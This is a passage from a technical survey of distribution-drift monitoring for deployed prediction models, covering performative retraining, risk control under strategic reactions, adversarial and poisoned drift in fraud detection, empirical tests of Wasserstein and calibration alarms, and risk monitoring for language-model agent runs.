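where S is the sensitivity. Suppose the lender repeatedly fits the best model to the latest data and then uses it, which produces new data. The tracking theorem already contains the main step of the proof: when the distribution moves by some distance in W1, the best parameters move by at most b/μ times that distance. If one retraining changes the parameters by d, the distribution moves by at most Sd, and the next retraining changes the parameters by at most (bS/μ)d. When bS/μ is below 1, the changes shrink towards zero and the model becomes stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

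For example, suppose the lender gives every applicant the same score θ, the loss is half the squared error, and the default rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ. Then b and μ are 1 and S is 0.5. Starting from a score of 0.1, retraining gives 0.15, then 0.175, then 0.1875, and the scores approach 0.2. At that score 20% of applicants default, so the model is calibrated. If the default rate were 0.1 + θ, S would be 1, and each retraining would raise the score by 0.1 until everyone defaulted.

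The stable model may not be the best one. In the first version of the example, the expected loss of a score θ on the data it produces is 0.05 + 0.15θ, which is 0.08 at the stable score of 0.2 and 0.05 at a score of 0. A score of 0 is badly calibrated, since 10% of applicants still default, but that is half the default rate at the stable score. Retraining can't lead to it, because each round treats the current default rate as given. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best parameters are at most 2LS/μ apart, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the case. Here that limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.2.

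In the trigger loop, one recalibration can therefore cause the next alarm. If S is 0.5 and the operator raises every score by 0.12, the distribution may move by another 0.06.

The sensitivity condition fails when decisions depend on a cut-off. Suppose the service gives every payment the same score and reviews them all if that score is above 0.5, and fraudsters then give up. Retraining lowers the score to 0, so the reviews stop, fraud returns, and the next retraining raises the score to 1. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with this structure in which retraining alternates forever and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students' chances of graduating also change abruptly at the cut-off for extra help.

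Farina and Perdomo show that the operator does not need the sensitivity condition if it chooses at random among a series of past models. The method that produced the models must have low ordinary regret, meaning its total loss is not much higher than the best fixed model's. In the example with reviews, fitting each model to all past data instead of only the latest round has this property. The scores settle near 0.5, fraud occurs in about half the rounds, and the average squared error approaches 0.25. No fixed score would have done better on the same data. The result holds for any response to the model, but it guarantees only stability. In the lending example, the random choice would still lead to a score near 0.2 instead of 0.

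### Moving a cut-off in safe steps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, aim to keep the expected loss within a budget while people react to the cut-off. In their credit example, the lender automatically accepts applicants whose score is below the cut-off, and the loss counts accepted applicants who later fall seriously behind on payments. The lender begins by accepting nobody automatically and then repeats four steps:

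1. Collect outcomes for a sample of applicants under the current cut-off.
2. Calculate the loss that each higher cut-off would have caused in this sample.
3. Add a margin for sampling error, and a second margin equal to τ times the increase in the cut-off.
4. Move to the highest cut-off for which the total stays within the budget, and stop once the increase becomes too small.

The second margin allows for applicants' reactions. Li and colleagues assume that the loss distribution moves by at most γ in W1 per unit of change in the cut-off. If τ is at least γ, then, with a chosen probability, every cut-off along the way stays within the budget, and the final one isn't much more cautious than necessary.

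The test used public credit data with simulated reactions, in which applicants lowered their scores by 0.3 whenever that was enough for acceptance. The loss budget was 0.30, each step used 2,000 applicants, and γ was at most 1.38. With τ = 1.38, the first step could raise the cut-off by no more than 0.30/1.38, or about 0.22. The loss stayed within the budget for values of τ above γ and for some smaller ones.

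γ is usually unknown, and Li and colleagues suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field. If a lender's estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The method also assumes that applicants' behaviour depends only on the cut-off, so a recession during the process could push the loss over the budget.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Calculating the loss at a higher cut-off requires outcomes for applicants above the current one. A lender that rejects these applicants never finds out whether they would have repaid. The same problem arises if the fraud service blocks risky payments instead of sending them to a reviewer.

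Suppose 80% of requests score 0.1 and 20% score 0.6, both scores match the actual fraud rates, and the service blocks the second group. If the fraud rate in the blocked group then falls to 0.1, the share of honest customers among blocked requests rises from 40% to 90%. Neither the scores nor the observed outcomes change, so the service keeps blocking the group. Scores that are too low are easier to correct, because fraud that the service lets through eventually appears in the labels.

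The missing outcomes also limit what anyone can verify about drift. If 10% of accepted requests are fraudulent and the outcomes of the other requests are unknown, the overall fraud rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. Two joint distributions that agree on everything the service observes can be 0.20 apart in W1, 200 times a daily drift rate of 0.001.

The service can recover the missing information by letting through a small random share of the requests it would normally block. If it lets through 5%, each of these requests should count 20 times when the service recalibrates. Estimating a fraud rate near 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 96 such requests, of which about 58 will be fraudulent. Limiting the experiment to small payments reduces the losses from fraud but provides no evidence about large payments. Human reviewers can supply labels without letting any fraud through,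 but a reviewer who knows the score may defer to it.

### Attackers who choose the inputs

*Concept drift* usually refers to changes that would have happened whichever model was in use. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes drift that depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers alter their inputs to get past it. Attackers can manipulate a drift detector in the same way.

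The tracking theorems cover an attacker who moves the distribution by at most D per step, because their proofs assume nothing about the direction of drift. But an attacker has no reason to stay within that limit, and may not need to exceed it to evade detection. Suppose 1% of requests are fraudulent, all score 0.9, and the service catches every one. If the fraudsters find a way to score 0.1, the service catches none, but W1 between the old and new scores is 0.008, which is less than the noise floor for 2,000 uniform scores.

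Attackers can also influence the data the operator uses to update the model. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes isolated false cases from groups of false cases that together resemble a genuine new pattern. Isolated cases can distort an update, but outlier filters may catch them. A coherent group can cause a false alarm and make the model adapt to a change that never happened. If the group coincides with real drift, it can slow or cancel the correct adaptation. It can also use up the labelling budget, since false cases look new and therefore worth labelling.

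An attacker can distort recalibration because it relies on a fairly small number of recent outcomes. Suppose 200 labelled requests with a score of 0.3 include 60 frauds, so the score is right. If an attacker adds 50 harmless requests with the same score, the observed fraud rate falls to 60/250, and recalibration lowers the score to 0.24. In general, if the attacker's requests make up a share q of the labels at a score, they can shift the recalibrated probability by up to q.

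Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector that uses a small neural network, which learns to reconstruct recent cases. The detector signals drift when the reconstruction error changes, and its training method reduces the influence of corrupted cases. They report that it is robust on streams with many labels and with few. However, they expect attacks to be occasional and to make up a small part of the data, and a patient attacker could violate both expectations.

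Trusted data offer protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The operator can keep a set of cases from sources that outsiders can't easily influence, such as random audits by investigators, and reject any recalibration that clearly raises the loss on them. The operator needs to renew this set regularly, or the check will also reject corrections for genuine drift. Limiting the number of labels that any one customer can contribute reduces q. Small update steps slow the effect of an attack. With a step size of 0.1, the false cases in the example would lower the score by only 0.006 on the first day, though the full error of 0.06 would build up if the attack continued.

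### Worst-case bounds

An operator can also calculate how much damage any change of a given size could do. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, derive such a bound for yes-or-no errors, where the bound L times W1 is useless because the loss jumps. Suppose the new distribution is at most ρ from the old one in W1, and choose any radius R. The average distance moved is at most ρ, so no more than a share ρ/R of the mass can move further than R. The remaining cases can produce an error only if there was a possible error within R of where they started. The new error rate is therefore at most

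$$\text{(share of old cases with a possible error within } R) + \frac{\rho}{R}$$

A larger R raises the first term and lowers the second, so the operator can try several values. Campi and colleagues estimate the first term from the training data alone. The bound holds even if an attacker chooses the new distribution after studying the finished model.

In the paper's example, the model is the smallest convex region containing 500 random points in a disk of radius 1, and an error is a new point outside the region. With ρ = 0.001, the best bound on the error rate was 0.209. Two deliberately harmful shifts of that size produced error rates of 0.072 and 0.118, so the bound was less than twice the higher rate.

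Training can prepare a model for such shifts with little loss of precision. Campi and colleagues used data from 12 test flights of a model aircraft to predict ranges for its lift, then tested the ranges on four other flights. Allowing for differences between flights made the ranges 18% wider and reduced the error rate on the new flights from 1.9% to 0.3%. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) applies a similar precaution to models that influence their own data. Each retraining minimises the worst-case loss over distributions near the latest one, and under the paper's assumptions the models converge to a neighbourhood of a stable model.

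All these results require a value for ρ. When an attacker causes the drift, the operator may be able to derive one from a limit on the attacker's share of traffic. If attackers send at most 1% of requests and no two requests are more than 1 apart, then changes in the attackers' requests move the distribution by at most 0.01. But the results only bound the error rate over all requests, so the model could still be wrong about every request in that 1%.

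### Abrupt changes and rare harm

The steady-state error assumes a limit on the drift rate, so it doesn't apply after a sudden change. If the fraud rate in the fraud example jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the score starts 0.4 too low, and with a step size of 0.1 the error takes 20 daily updates to fall below 0.05. Refitting the score on 200 labels from after the jump would reduce the typical error to about 0.035 in one day. An alarm is therefore most valuable after a sudden change, because the operator then knows to discard old data. If the jump affects only outcomes, the alarm has to be based on labels. A limit on total drift doesn't exclude jumps, since a yearly total of 0.365 could come from drift of 0.001 every day or from a single jump.

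Even when drift is slow, the guarantees cover only average loss. An expected loss of 0.01 could mean a loss of 1 on 1% of requests and none on the rest. A service that handles 200 payment requests a day would then have two complete failures a day, possibly on the two largest payments.

Li and colleagues extend their method to the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. If these cases are a share p of the total, the margin for applicants' reactions has to be 1/p times as large, because all of the movement could fall on them. Their test used the worst 10%, so the margin was ten times as large. Each step used 10,000 applicants instead of 2,000, partly because only 6.4% of applicants fell seriously behind on payments.

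For the same reason, W1 is less useful for rarer harm. The average loss over the worst share p of cases can change by at most L × W1/p. With L = 1 and W1 = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for the worst 10% of cases but 1 for the worst 1%, which is uninformative if no loss can exceed 1. Rare cases also have few labels. If a type of fraud occurs once in 100,000 requests, a random sample of 10,000 contains no example of it about 90% of the time. The service can limit the harm from such cases more reliably with a rule that doesn't depend on the score, such as a limit on payments made without human approval.

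## Do distance alarms coincide with real losses of accuracy?

In experiments on images, network traffic and payments, distances between old and new cases rose during some large losses of accuracy. But they also rose when the model was still working well, and stayed flat during other losses. Tests of a model's errors or calibration measure the loss of performance directly, but they can't be run until outcomes are known. A distance is therefore most useful for deciding when to obtain outcomes early. Several of the experiments used distances other than W1. None used patient data, so they provide no direct evidence for hospitals.

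### Simulated shifts in images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared drift tests other than W1 on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). They altered the images in ten ways and counted how often each method rejected the hypothesis of no change at the 5% level. Most methods reduced each image to a few numbers, then applied either a KS test to each number, with a Bonferroni correction, or one MMD test to all of them together.

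The best method overall ran KS tests on the ten class probabilities that the image classifier itself produced. The table gives its detection rates.

| Change to the images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Moderate rotation, shifting and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Small alterations designed to fool a classifier | 43% | 83% | 90% |
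| Removal of images from one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Average over all ten changes | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Each rate for a single change comes from about 30 trials, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The rates also depend on how many images changed. When only 10% of the images changed, the method detected the change 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% with 1,000.

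KS tests on the raw pixels detected only 36% of changes with 100 images. One likely reason is the Bonferroni correction. Each colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so each test must be significant at about the 0.0016% level, compared with 0.5% for ten class probabilities. This is a reason to monitor a model's outputs before its inputs.

Rabanser and colleagues detected some shifts that did not reduce accuracy. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one range of angles, then evaluated it on photographs from the opposite side. Their shift tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which many researchers treat as samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. This difference was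 highly significant, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, but it was harmless.

To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, then checked the original model's accuracy on the images that looked most clearly new. This requires few labels, but it can exaggerate the damage. If 10% of cases have changed, and the model gets half of these and 5% of the rest wrong, its error rate is 50% on the most unusual cases but only 9.5% overall. Estimating the overall rate requires a random sample.

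### A year of network traffic

Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, tested W1 alarms on a year of real traffic from the main lines of an internet provider. Their model uses the sizes, directions and timing of the first packets in an encrypted connection to identify which of more than a hundred online services it belongs to. The researchers replayed the year in four steps:

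1. Train the model on the first week.
2. For each new window, typically a day, compute a normalised W1 for every feature.
3. Average these distances, giving each feature a weight equal to its importance to the model.
4. If the average reaches 0.05, replace the oldest training cases with new ones and retrain.

The weights are meant to prevent alarms over changes in features that have little effect on the model's predictions. Suppose one of ten features has moved by 0.4 and the others haven't moved. The equally weighted average is 0.04, which is below the threshold. If that feature accounts for half of the model's total feature importance, the weighted average is 0.20, which triggers an alarm. If it accounts for only 1%, the weighted average is 0.004.

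The table compares the two kinds of average, with and without retraining. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the model's identifications that are right with the share of cases it finds.

| Policy | Weights | Alarms | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | Equal | 335 | 0.546 |
| Never retrain | By importance | 191 | 0.546 |
| Retrain after each alarm | Equal | 28 | 0.856 |
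| Retrain after each alarm | By importance | 33 | 0.857 |

Weighting cut the number of alarms by 43% when the model was never retrained, but the alarms it removed were not necessarily false. The provider's monitoring infrastructure changed in March, and Soukup and colleagues report that the original model remained inaccurate from then on. If each window was one day, about 275 windows came after March, so the weighted monitor must have raised no alarm on at least 80 days when the model was inaccurate. When alarms led to retraining, weighting made almost no difference to accuracy.

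The timing of the alarms is more informative than their number. In March, the distance peaked as F1 fell sharply, and several retrainings in a row helped the model adapt. At weekends, the distance rose almost to the threshold, but performance did not change significantly. From May to July, F1 declined between alarms while the distance hardly changed. There was a similar mismatch in *TRACE*, where the distance fell between two rounds of training while the change in error grew.

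Retraining clearly helped, but the study can't show that the alarms came at good times to retrain. The weighted monitor triggered 33 retrainings, or about one every 11 days. Soukup and colleagues didn't compare this with a schedule of 33 retrainings, although they argue that retraining on a schedule wastes resources. They also had labels for every window at once, which a live system might not have.

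In a further test, they removed the 28 services whose traffic had drifted most often. The average F1 for the remaining services was 0.91, and the monitor triggered 53 retrainings. But they chose those 28 using the whole year's data, which an operator wouldn't have in advance, so an operator can't expect the same gain.

### Drift added to real payments

Real drift rarely comes with a record of what changed, so Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added known changes to 590,540 real online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day windows without using their labels. The monitors compared features and scores, mainly using PSI, and tracked how uncertain the model was. In the table, "altered labels" means that a growing share of frauds were relabelled as legitimate.

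| Change | F1 in first window | F1 in fifth window | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.142 | – |
| Noise in three features | 0.179 | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Noise and altered labels | 0.171 | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
| Altered labels only | 0.162 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

In the first window with noise, the monitors detected a change that had not reduced F1. When only the labels were altered, they detected nothing, although F1 fell almost to zero. They could not detect this change because the features and scores were unchanged. The fall in F1 was also larger than a typical change in fraud would cause. Relabelling reduced the share of fraud in the last window from 3.4% to 0.2%, so almost every transaction the model flagged was now legitimate.

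The detection rate of 5 out of 5 is also optimistic. Solozobov counted a change as detected if a combined monitoring score differed by more than 0.05 from its value for the same window without the change. An operator can't make this comparison, having no unchanged copy of the same transactions. The feature monitor alone separated the changed windows from the unchanged ones, but it reached its maximum reading in the first window, so it couldn't show that the harm was growing.

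Changes in the model's scores tracked the harm from noise more closely. PSI between old and new scores (converted back from Solozobov's normalised values) was 0.08 with noise and 0.07 without it in the first window, and 0.35 with noise and 0.12 without it in the fifth. A threshold of 0.2, which Solozobov describes as typical in financial services, would have flagged the last two windows with noise and none without it. But with both noise and altered labels, it would have flagged only the fifth window, although F1 had already dropped to 0.110 by the third, compared with 0.152 without the changes. These results come from one dataset and a weak model, so the exact values may not hold for other services.

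### Testing the loss directly

A service that receives outcomes can monitor expected loss instead of distance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) proposes a test that does not flag harmless drift. In one of the paper's examples, the share of cases in one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the model still works well because the classes are easy to tell apart. If the model scores the two classes near 0 and 1, W1 between old and new scores is about 0.4, which would set off almost any distance alarm.

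Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a loss with a known maximum, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and a tolerance ε for how much the expected loss may rise.
2. From labelled cases collected before deployment, calculate an upper bound U on the original expected loss.
3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound L_t on the average expected loss since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm when L_t is greater than U + ε.

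If both bounds hold, an alarm means that the average loss has risen by more than ε. The lower bound must hold at every step simultaneously, which makes it more cautious than an ordinary confidence limit but lets the operator check it after every outcome. With a 5% limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whereas repeating an ordinary test increases that chance. The guarantee requires only that cases be independent and the loss bounded, so it holds under any kind of drift.

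An alarm this cautious requires many outcomes. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the service has 10,000 labelled cases from before deployment. A standard formula puts U about 1.4 points above the observed error rate, so L_t must come within 3.6 points of the new rate to trigger an alarm. With the simple bound used in Drift2Act, this takes about 8,400 outcomes, or 42 days at 200 a day. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses, which can require far fewer outcomes.

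The average since monitoring began also reacts slowly to late changes. If the error rate is 10% for a year and then 20%, the average takes another year to reach 15%. The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The probability of ever having a false alarm is then no longer limited to 5%, so the operator has to judge the method by the average time between false alarms.

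### Saving labels with a second model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels that this test needs. A second model guesses the labels of cases whose outcomes are unknown, and a small sample of true labels corrects the bias in the guesses. In the simplest version, the estimate is

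$$\text{average guessed loss on unlabelled cases} + \text{average (true loss − guessed loss) on labelled cases}$$

For example, suppose the guessed labels imply an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, the guesses imply 11%, but the true error rate is 15%. Adding this 4-point difference to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the guesses are, provided that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. But the second model saves labels only if its guessed losses vary with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues multiply the guessed losses by a factor that they adjust using past data. With the best factor, the variance is the variance from true labels alone times

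$$1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}$$

where ρ is the correlation between guessed and true losses, n the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 23%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 76%. If both models miss a new kind of fraud, the guesses contribute nothing to detecting it and the true labels have to do all the work.

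The new method needed modestly fewer labels in the experiments. The monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the average loss passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, so it needed about 160 labels after step 600 instead of 200. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

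The second test monitored a language model that answered questions, some of which became too hard for it. The loss passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Alarms came earlier when the labeller made better guesses, at step 509 on average with a small model and step 450 with GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25% by default, and a lower one would delay all of these alarms.

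### Testing calibration continuously

A model's average loss can rise because cases have become harder to predict, even if its probabilities are still right. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) instead tests whether calibration has changed. Its method, PITMonitor, is for models that predict a probability distribution for a numerical outcome. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If the model is calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

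For each new outcome, PITMonitor does the following:

1. Calculate the PIT value and rank it among all earlier ones. If calibration hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. Compare the rank with a histogram of past ranks, scaled to their position between 0 and 1. This gives a factor that averages 1 when nothing has changed and can average more when new values start to cluster.
3. Multiply the factors together, with an adjustment for not knowing when a change might have begun.
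4. Raise an alarm when the product reaches 20, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

An operator can adapt the same idea to a yes-or-no outcome such as fraud, although Farran tested only numerical outcomes. For a request with score s, the operator draws the PIT value at random between 0 and 1 − s if the request is legitimate, and between 1 − s and 1 if it is fraudulent. In the earlier example where the fraud rates of large and small payments swap, W1 between inputs or scores remains zero, but the share of PIT values below 0.1 or above 0.9 rises from 20% to 91%.

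Farran compared PITMonitor with older detectors on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 cases before drift and 2,500 after. The table shows the average delay, in cases, for PITMonitor and for ADWIN, which adjusts its own window length.

| Drift | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all features | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, over 500 cases | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three stages | 1,919 | 115 |

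PITMonitor and ADWIN both detected the drift in every stream where they hadn't already raised a false alarm. PITMonitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams and ADWIN in 0.9%, so in this test ADWIN had fewer false alarms and detected the drift in more streams. However, ADWIN has no guarantee for unlimited monitoring. With default settings, four of the other six detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams.

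PITMonitor is slow to detect local drift because most PIT values still look normal. It is also slow after a long stable period, because its histogram then contains so many old ranks that new ones hardly change it. New cases also join the comparison group, so the signal fades with time. If 10,000 cases came before the change and 10,000 after it, half of the group follows the new pattern. PITMonitor can therefore miss a weak change altogether.

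PITMonitor raises an alarm for any change in calibration, including an improvement, but not for a model that has been badly calibrated from the start. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes tests that reject only overconfident forecasts and tolerate small errors. The tolerance matters with large samples. In one of Valentin's examples, the same pattern of errors passes an ordinary test with 50 cases but fails it with 500. A fraud service could test only for scores that are too low by more than a chosen amount.

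### The cost of waiting for outcomes

Tests of loss and calibration can't detect a change until outcomes arrive. Card customers may report fraud days or weeks after a payment, and Solozobov notes that payment companies often wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a model. Medical outcomes can take months or years. With a 60-day delay and the volume in Solozobov's dataset, about 3,200 transactions a day, a company would score about 195,000 transactions after a change, including some 6,800 frauds, before it saw the outcome of any of them.

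Solozobov also measures the effect of waiting with a score for how well the available evidence supports decisions about the model. In a simulation without drift, this score fell below its limit of 0.5 after about 32 days. By day 60, it was 0.42 without drift and 0.24 with concept drift. But these scores depend on assumed rates of decline, such as a loss of about 2% a day in the freshness of evidence, so the actual loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller than they suggest.

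An operator can estimate the total number of frauds from early reports. If customers usually report 40% of frauds within a week, 20 reports in the first week suggest about 50 frauds in total. This estimate is wrong if customers start reporting faster or if the frauds reported early are unlike the rest. The operator can also estimate the model's error rate from its scores, without any outcomes, but only while the model is calibrated. Solozobov warns that such estimates are usually too optimistic after concept drift.

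Suppose the fraud service handles 200 requests a day, outcomes take 60 days, and the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. If the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas starts when the change occurs and needs 8,400 outcomes, it raises an alarm after about 102 days. By then, the service has made about 2,040 extra errors because of the change. If the scores have shifted enough to set off a distance alarm within a week, the service has made only about 140 extra errors by that alarm, and reviewers can immediately check a random sample of 200 recent requests. The standard error of the estimated error rate is about 2.8 points, so a rise of 10 points is easy to see.

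Most checks made after an alarm would find no harm. Suppose that out of 100 windows, 2 contain harmful drift, 10 contain harmless drift and 88 contain none. If the monitor detects 80% of drift of either kind and has a 5% false-alarm rate, it raises about 14 alarms, of which 1.6 are for harmful drift. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, close to what the Trendyol researchers measured, it would raise about 18. Checking 200 requests after each of the 14 alarms takes 2,800 labels, compared with 20,000 for checking every window. However, the monitor would miss a fifth of the harmful changes, and more if some of them don't affect the scores.

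Reviewing a small random sample at fixed intervals detects those changes. With 200 rapid reviews a month, the service would notice the doubled error rate within about a month, even if no distance changed. Reviewers may still mistake well-disguised fraud for honest requests, so the service should compare their judgements with the final outcomes once those are known.

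## How does the method carry over to risk models for language-model agents?

The monitoring loop carries over, but the Wasserstein distance is harder to interpret and labels are harder to get. An agent is a program in which a language model retrieves documents, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment system, and answers or acts. A risk model for agents may score a prompt, a single tool call or a whole run. Six studies from 2026 examined such models under drift, but none tested a W1 alarm. Where they compared other measures of drift with errors, the two were only weakly related.

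### What changes when the case is a prompt or a run

The operator compares embeddings of prompts, as with images, but must also summarize each agent run, for example by the tools called, the number of steps and how well the retrieved documents match the question. W1 can only detect changes that appear in this summary. If the summary records which tools the agent called but not whether their answers were right, W1 stays at zero when a tool starts returning wrong prices.

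In the same week, users can start asking new questions, a tool provider can change its output format, and the developer can install a new language model. A single distance between old and new runs can't separate these causes. If the operator replays stored requests on the new system, any systematic difference from the old runs comes from the agent or its tools. Agents often act differently when they repeat a task, so the operator also needs to replay the requests twice on the old system to measure how much its runs vary by chance.

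Customers report fraud, but they may never notice that an agent based its answer on the wrong document. Labels therefore come from audits by people, fixed validation rules or another language model. If auditors become stricter, the recorded failure rate rises as it would under concept drift, even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Scoring and accepting a whole run

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate a rule that either accepts a run or intervenes. The method uses conformal risk control, which limits an expected loss in much the same way as the conformal cut-offs described earlier limit missed fraud. It has four steps:

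1. Give each step of a run a score between 0 and 1. For a retrieval step, this could be one minus the retrieval system's confidence.
2. Combine the step scores S₁, …, S_T into a run score.
3. Audit a set of past runs and record which ones failed at any step.
4. Choose an accept threshold λ. The system accepts a run whose score is at most λ. Otherwise it retrieves again, calls a safer tool, abstains or asks a human.

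The default run score is

$$S = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{T}(1-S_j)$$

Step scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 give a run score of 0.35, which is the probability of at least one failure if the step scores are calibrated and the steps fail independently. Ten steps at 0.05 each give 0.40, but if a single bad document makes all ten fail together, the true probability is 0.05. The method can tolerate this error because it sets λ from audited runs and doesn't treat the run score as a probability. But longer runs get higher scores, so the scores drift if the agent starts taking more steps, even if the quality of its work hasn't changed.

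The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run that fails, and 0 otherwise. With n audited runs, λ is the largest threshold for which the number of accepted failures plus one, divided by n + 1, is at most a target α. With 999 runs and α = 0.08, the system can accept up to 79 failures. If future runs come from the same distribution, their expected loss is at most α. Steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, because each run counts as one case.

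The target limits the share of all runs that are accepted and then fail, not the failure rate among accepted runs. In one test, an agent answered questions from passages in SQuAD, a public dataset, and retrieval and tool use became harder halfway through. After the change, the full method had an expected loss of 0.055, below the target of 0.08, but it intervened in 86.4% of runs. It accepted the other 13.6%, and about 40% of those failed (0.055/0.136).

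A rule that scored only the final answer had an expected loss of 0.355 in the same test, because an answer can look right even when the retrieved passage doesn't support it.

### Weights, effective sample size and the W1 bound

Opoku and Banahene follow drift by giving more weight to stored runs that resemble the current ones. The weight of a stored run is proportional to exp(−d/h), where d is the distance between its summary and the current summary, and h controls how fast the weight falls as d grows. The effective sample size is 1/Σwᵢ², where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. It is 1,000 for 1,000 equally weighted runs, but about 4 if one of them has half the total weight and the others share the rest equally.

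Let P_t be the current distribution of runs and P_w the weighted distribution of stored runs. The paper's drift theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{expected loss under } P_t \;\le\; \alpha + L\,W_1(P_t,P_w)$$

To get this guarantee, the operator must choose a threshold whose weighted loss on the stored runs is at most α − ε. The safety margin ε is √(ln(m/δ)/(2n_eff)), where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n_eff is the effective sample size.

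This margin can be as large as the target itself. In the SQuAD test, n_eff averaged 321. With δ = 0.05 and more than three candidate thresholds, ε exceeds 0.08, so no threshold can meet the condition. The theorem therefore can't explain the low loss in that test unless the search was very coarse or δ was much larger.

The term L times W1 is an assumption in this theorem. The earlier derivation doesn't apply because the loss jumps at λ, just as the fraud service's decision jumps at its review cut-off.

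In most of the experiments, adding weights helped less than switching from final answers to whole runs. Over 20 repetitions of a simulation, the average loss after drift was 0.110 when the rule scored only final answers, 0.024 when it scored whole runs with a fixed threshold, and 0.019 when weights were also used. The SQuAD test is an exception, where adding weights and the correction for effective sample size reduced the loss from 0.229 to 0.055.

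### How the drift term was estimated

The experiments replace W1 with the distance between the average summary in the current window and the weighted average of the stored summaries. Because this distance compares only averages, it can be much smaller than W1, so multiplying it by L can give a smaller value than the theorem requires.

To estimate L, Opoku and Banahene first propose comparing pairs of audited runs. They divide the difference in outcome by the distance between the summaries and take the 90th or 95th percentile of these slopes. This doesn't work when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail and outcomes are pass or fail, only 9.5% of pairs have different outcomes, so the 90th percentile is 0.

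Their drift-margin audit instead compares rolling windows of 60 runs from before the shift. For each pair of windows at least 0.25 standardised units apart, it divides the difference in failure rate by the distance to get a slope. The 90th percentile of the slopes was 0.246 and the 95th was 0.273. Much of this slope could be noise. If 10% of runs fail, chance alone typically makes the failure rates of two separate windows differ by about 5.5 percentage points, which gives a slope of 0.22 at the minimum distance. The estimate could also be too low, since windows from before the shift may not contain the kind of change that comes later.

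After the shift, the median drift margin (the estimated drift term plus ε) was 0.675. Adding the target of 0.08 gives an upper limit of 0.755 on the expected loss, but the actual loss was 0.003. The system intervened in 97.7% of runs, so the loss couldn't have exceeded 0.023 however large the drift was. The margin rose after the shift, as a warning signal should, but it wasn't a useful estimate of the loss.

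Opoku and Banahene call the margin a warning, not a certificate. They add that a low drift score can be misleading if the run summary omits the cause of failure, and that the method controls the wrong quantity if the step score is poor. Their test agent used deterministic tools and no commercial language model, so they don't claim that the results apply to agents in production.

### What drift weights add to online adjustment

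*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies a stricter test to similar weights. In this test, a service predicts an upper limit q_t on the loss of its next response, such as the probability of a wrong answer. A violation occurs when the actual loss exceeds q_t. If the limit is too high, the service can abstain or ask for a review.

The limit q_t is roughly the 1 − α_t quantile of weighted past losses. After each response, the method updates the level α_t:

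$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where err_t is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. With a target of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a violation lowers α_t by 0.009, which raises the limit, and every response without a violation raises α_t by 0.001. The changes cancel when one response in ten is a violation.

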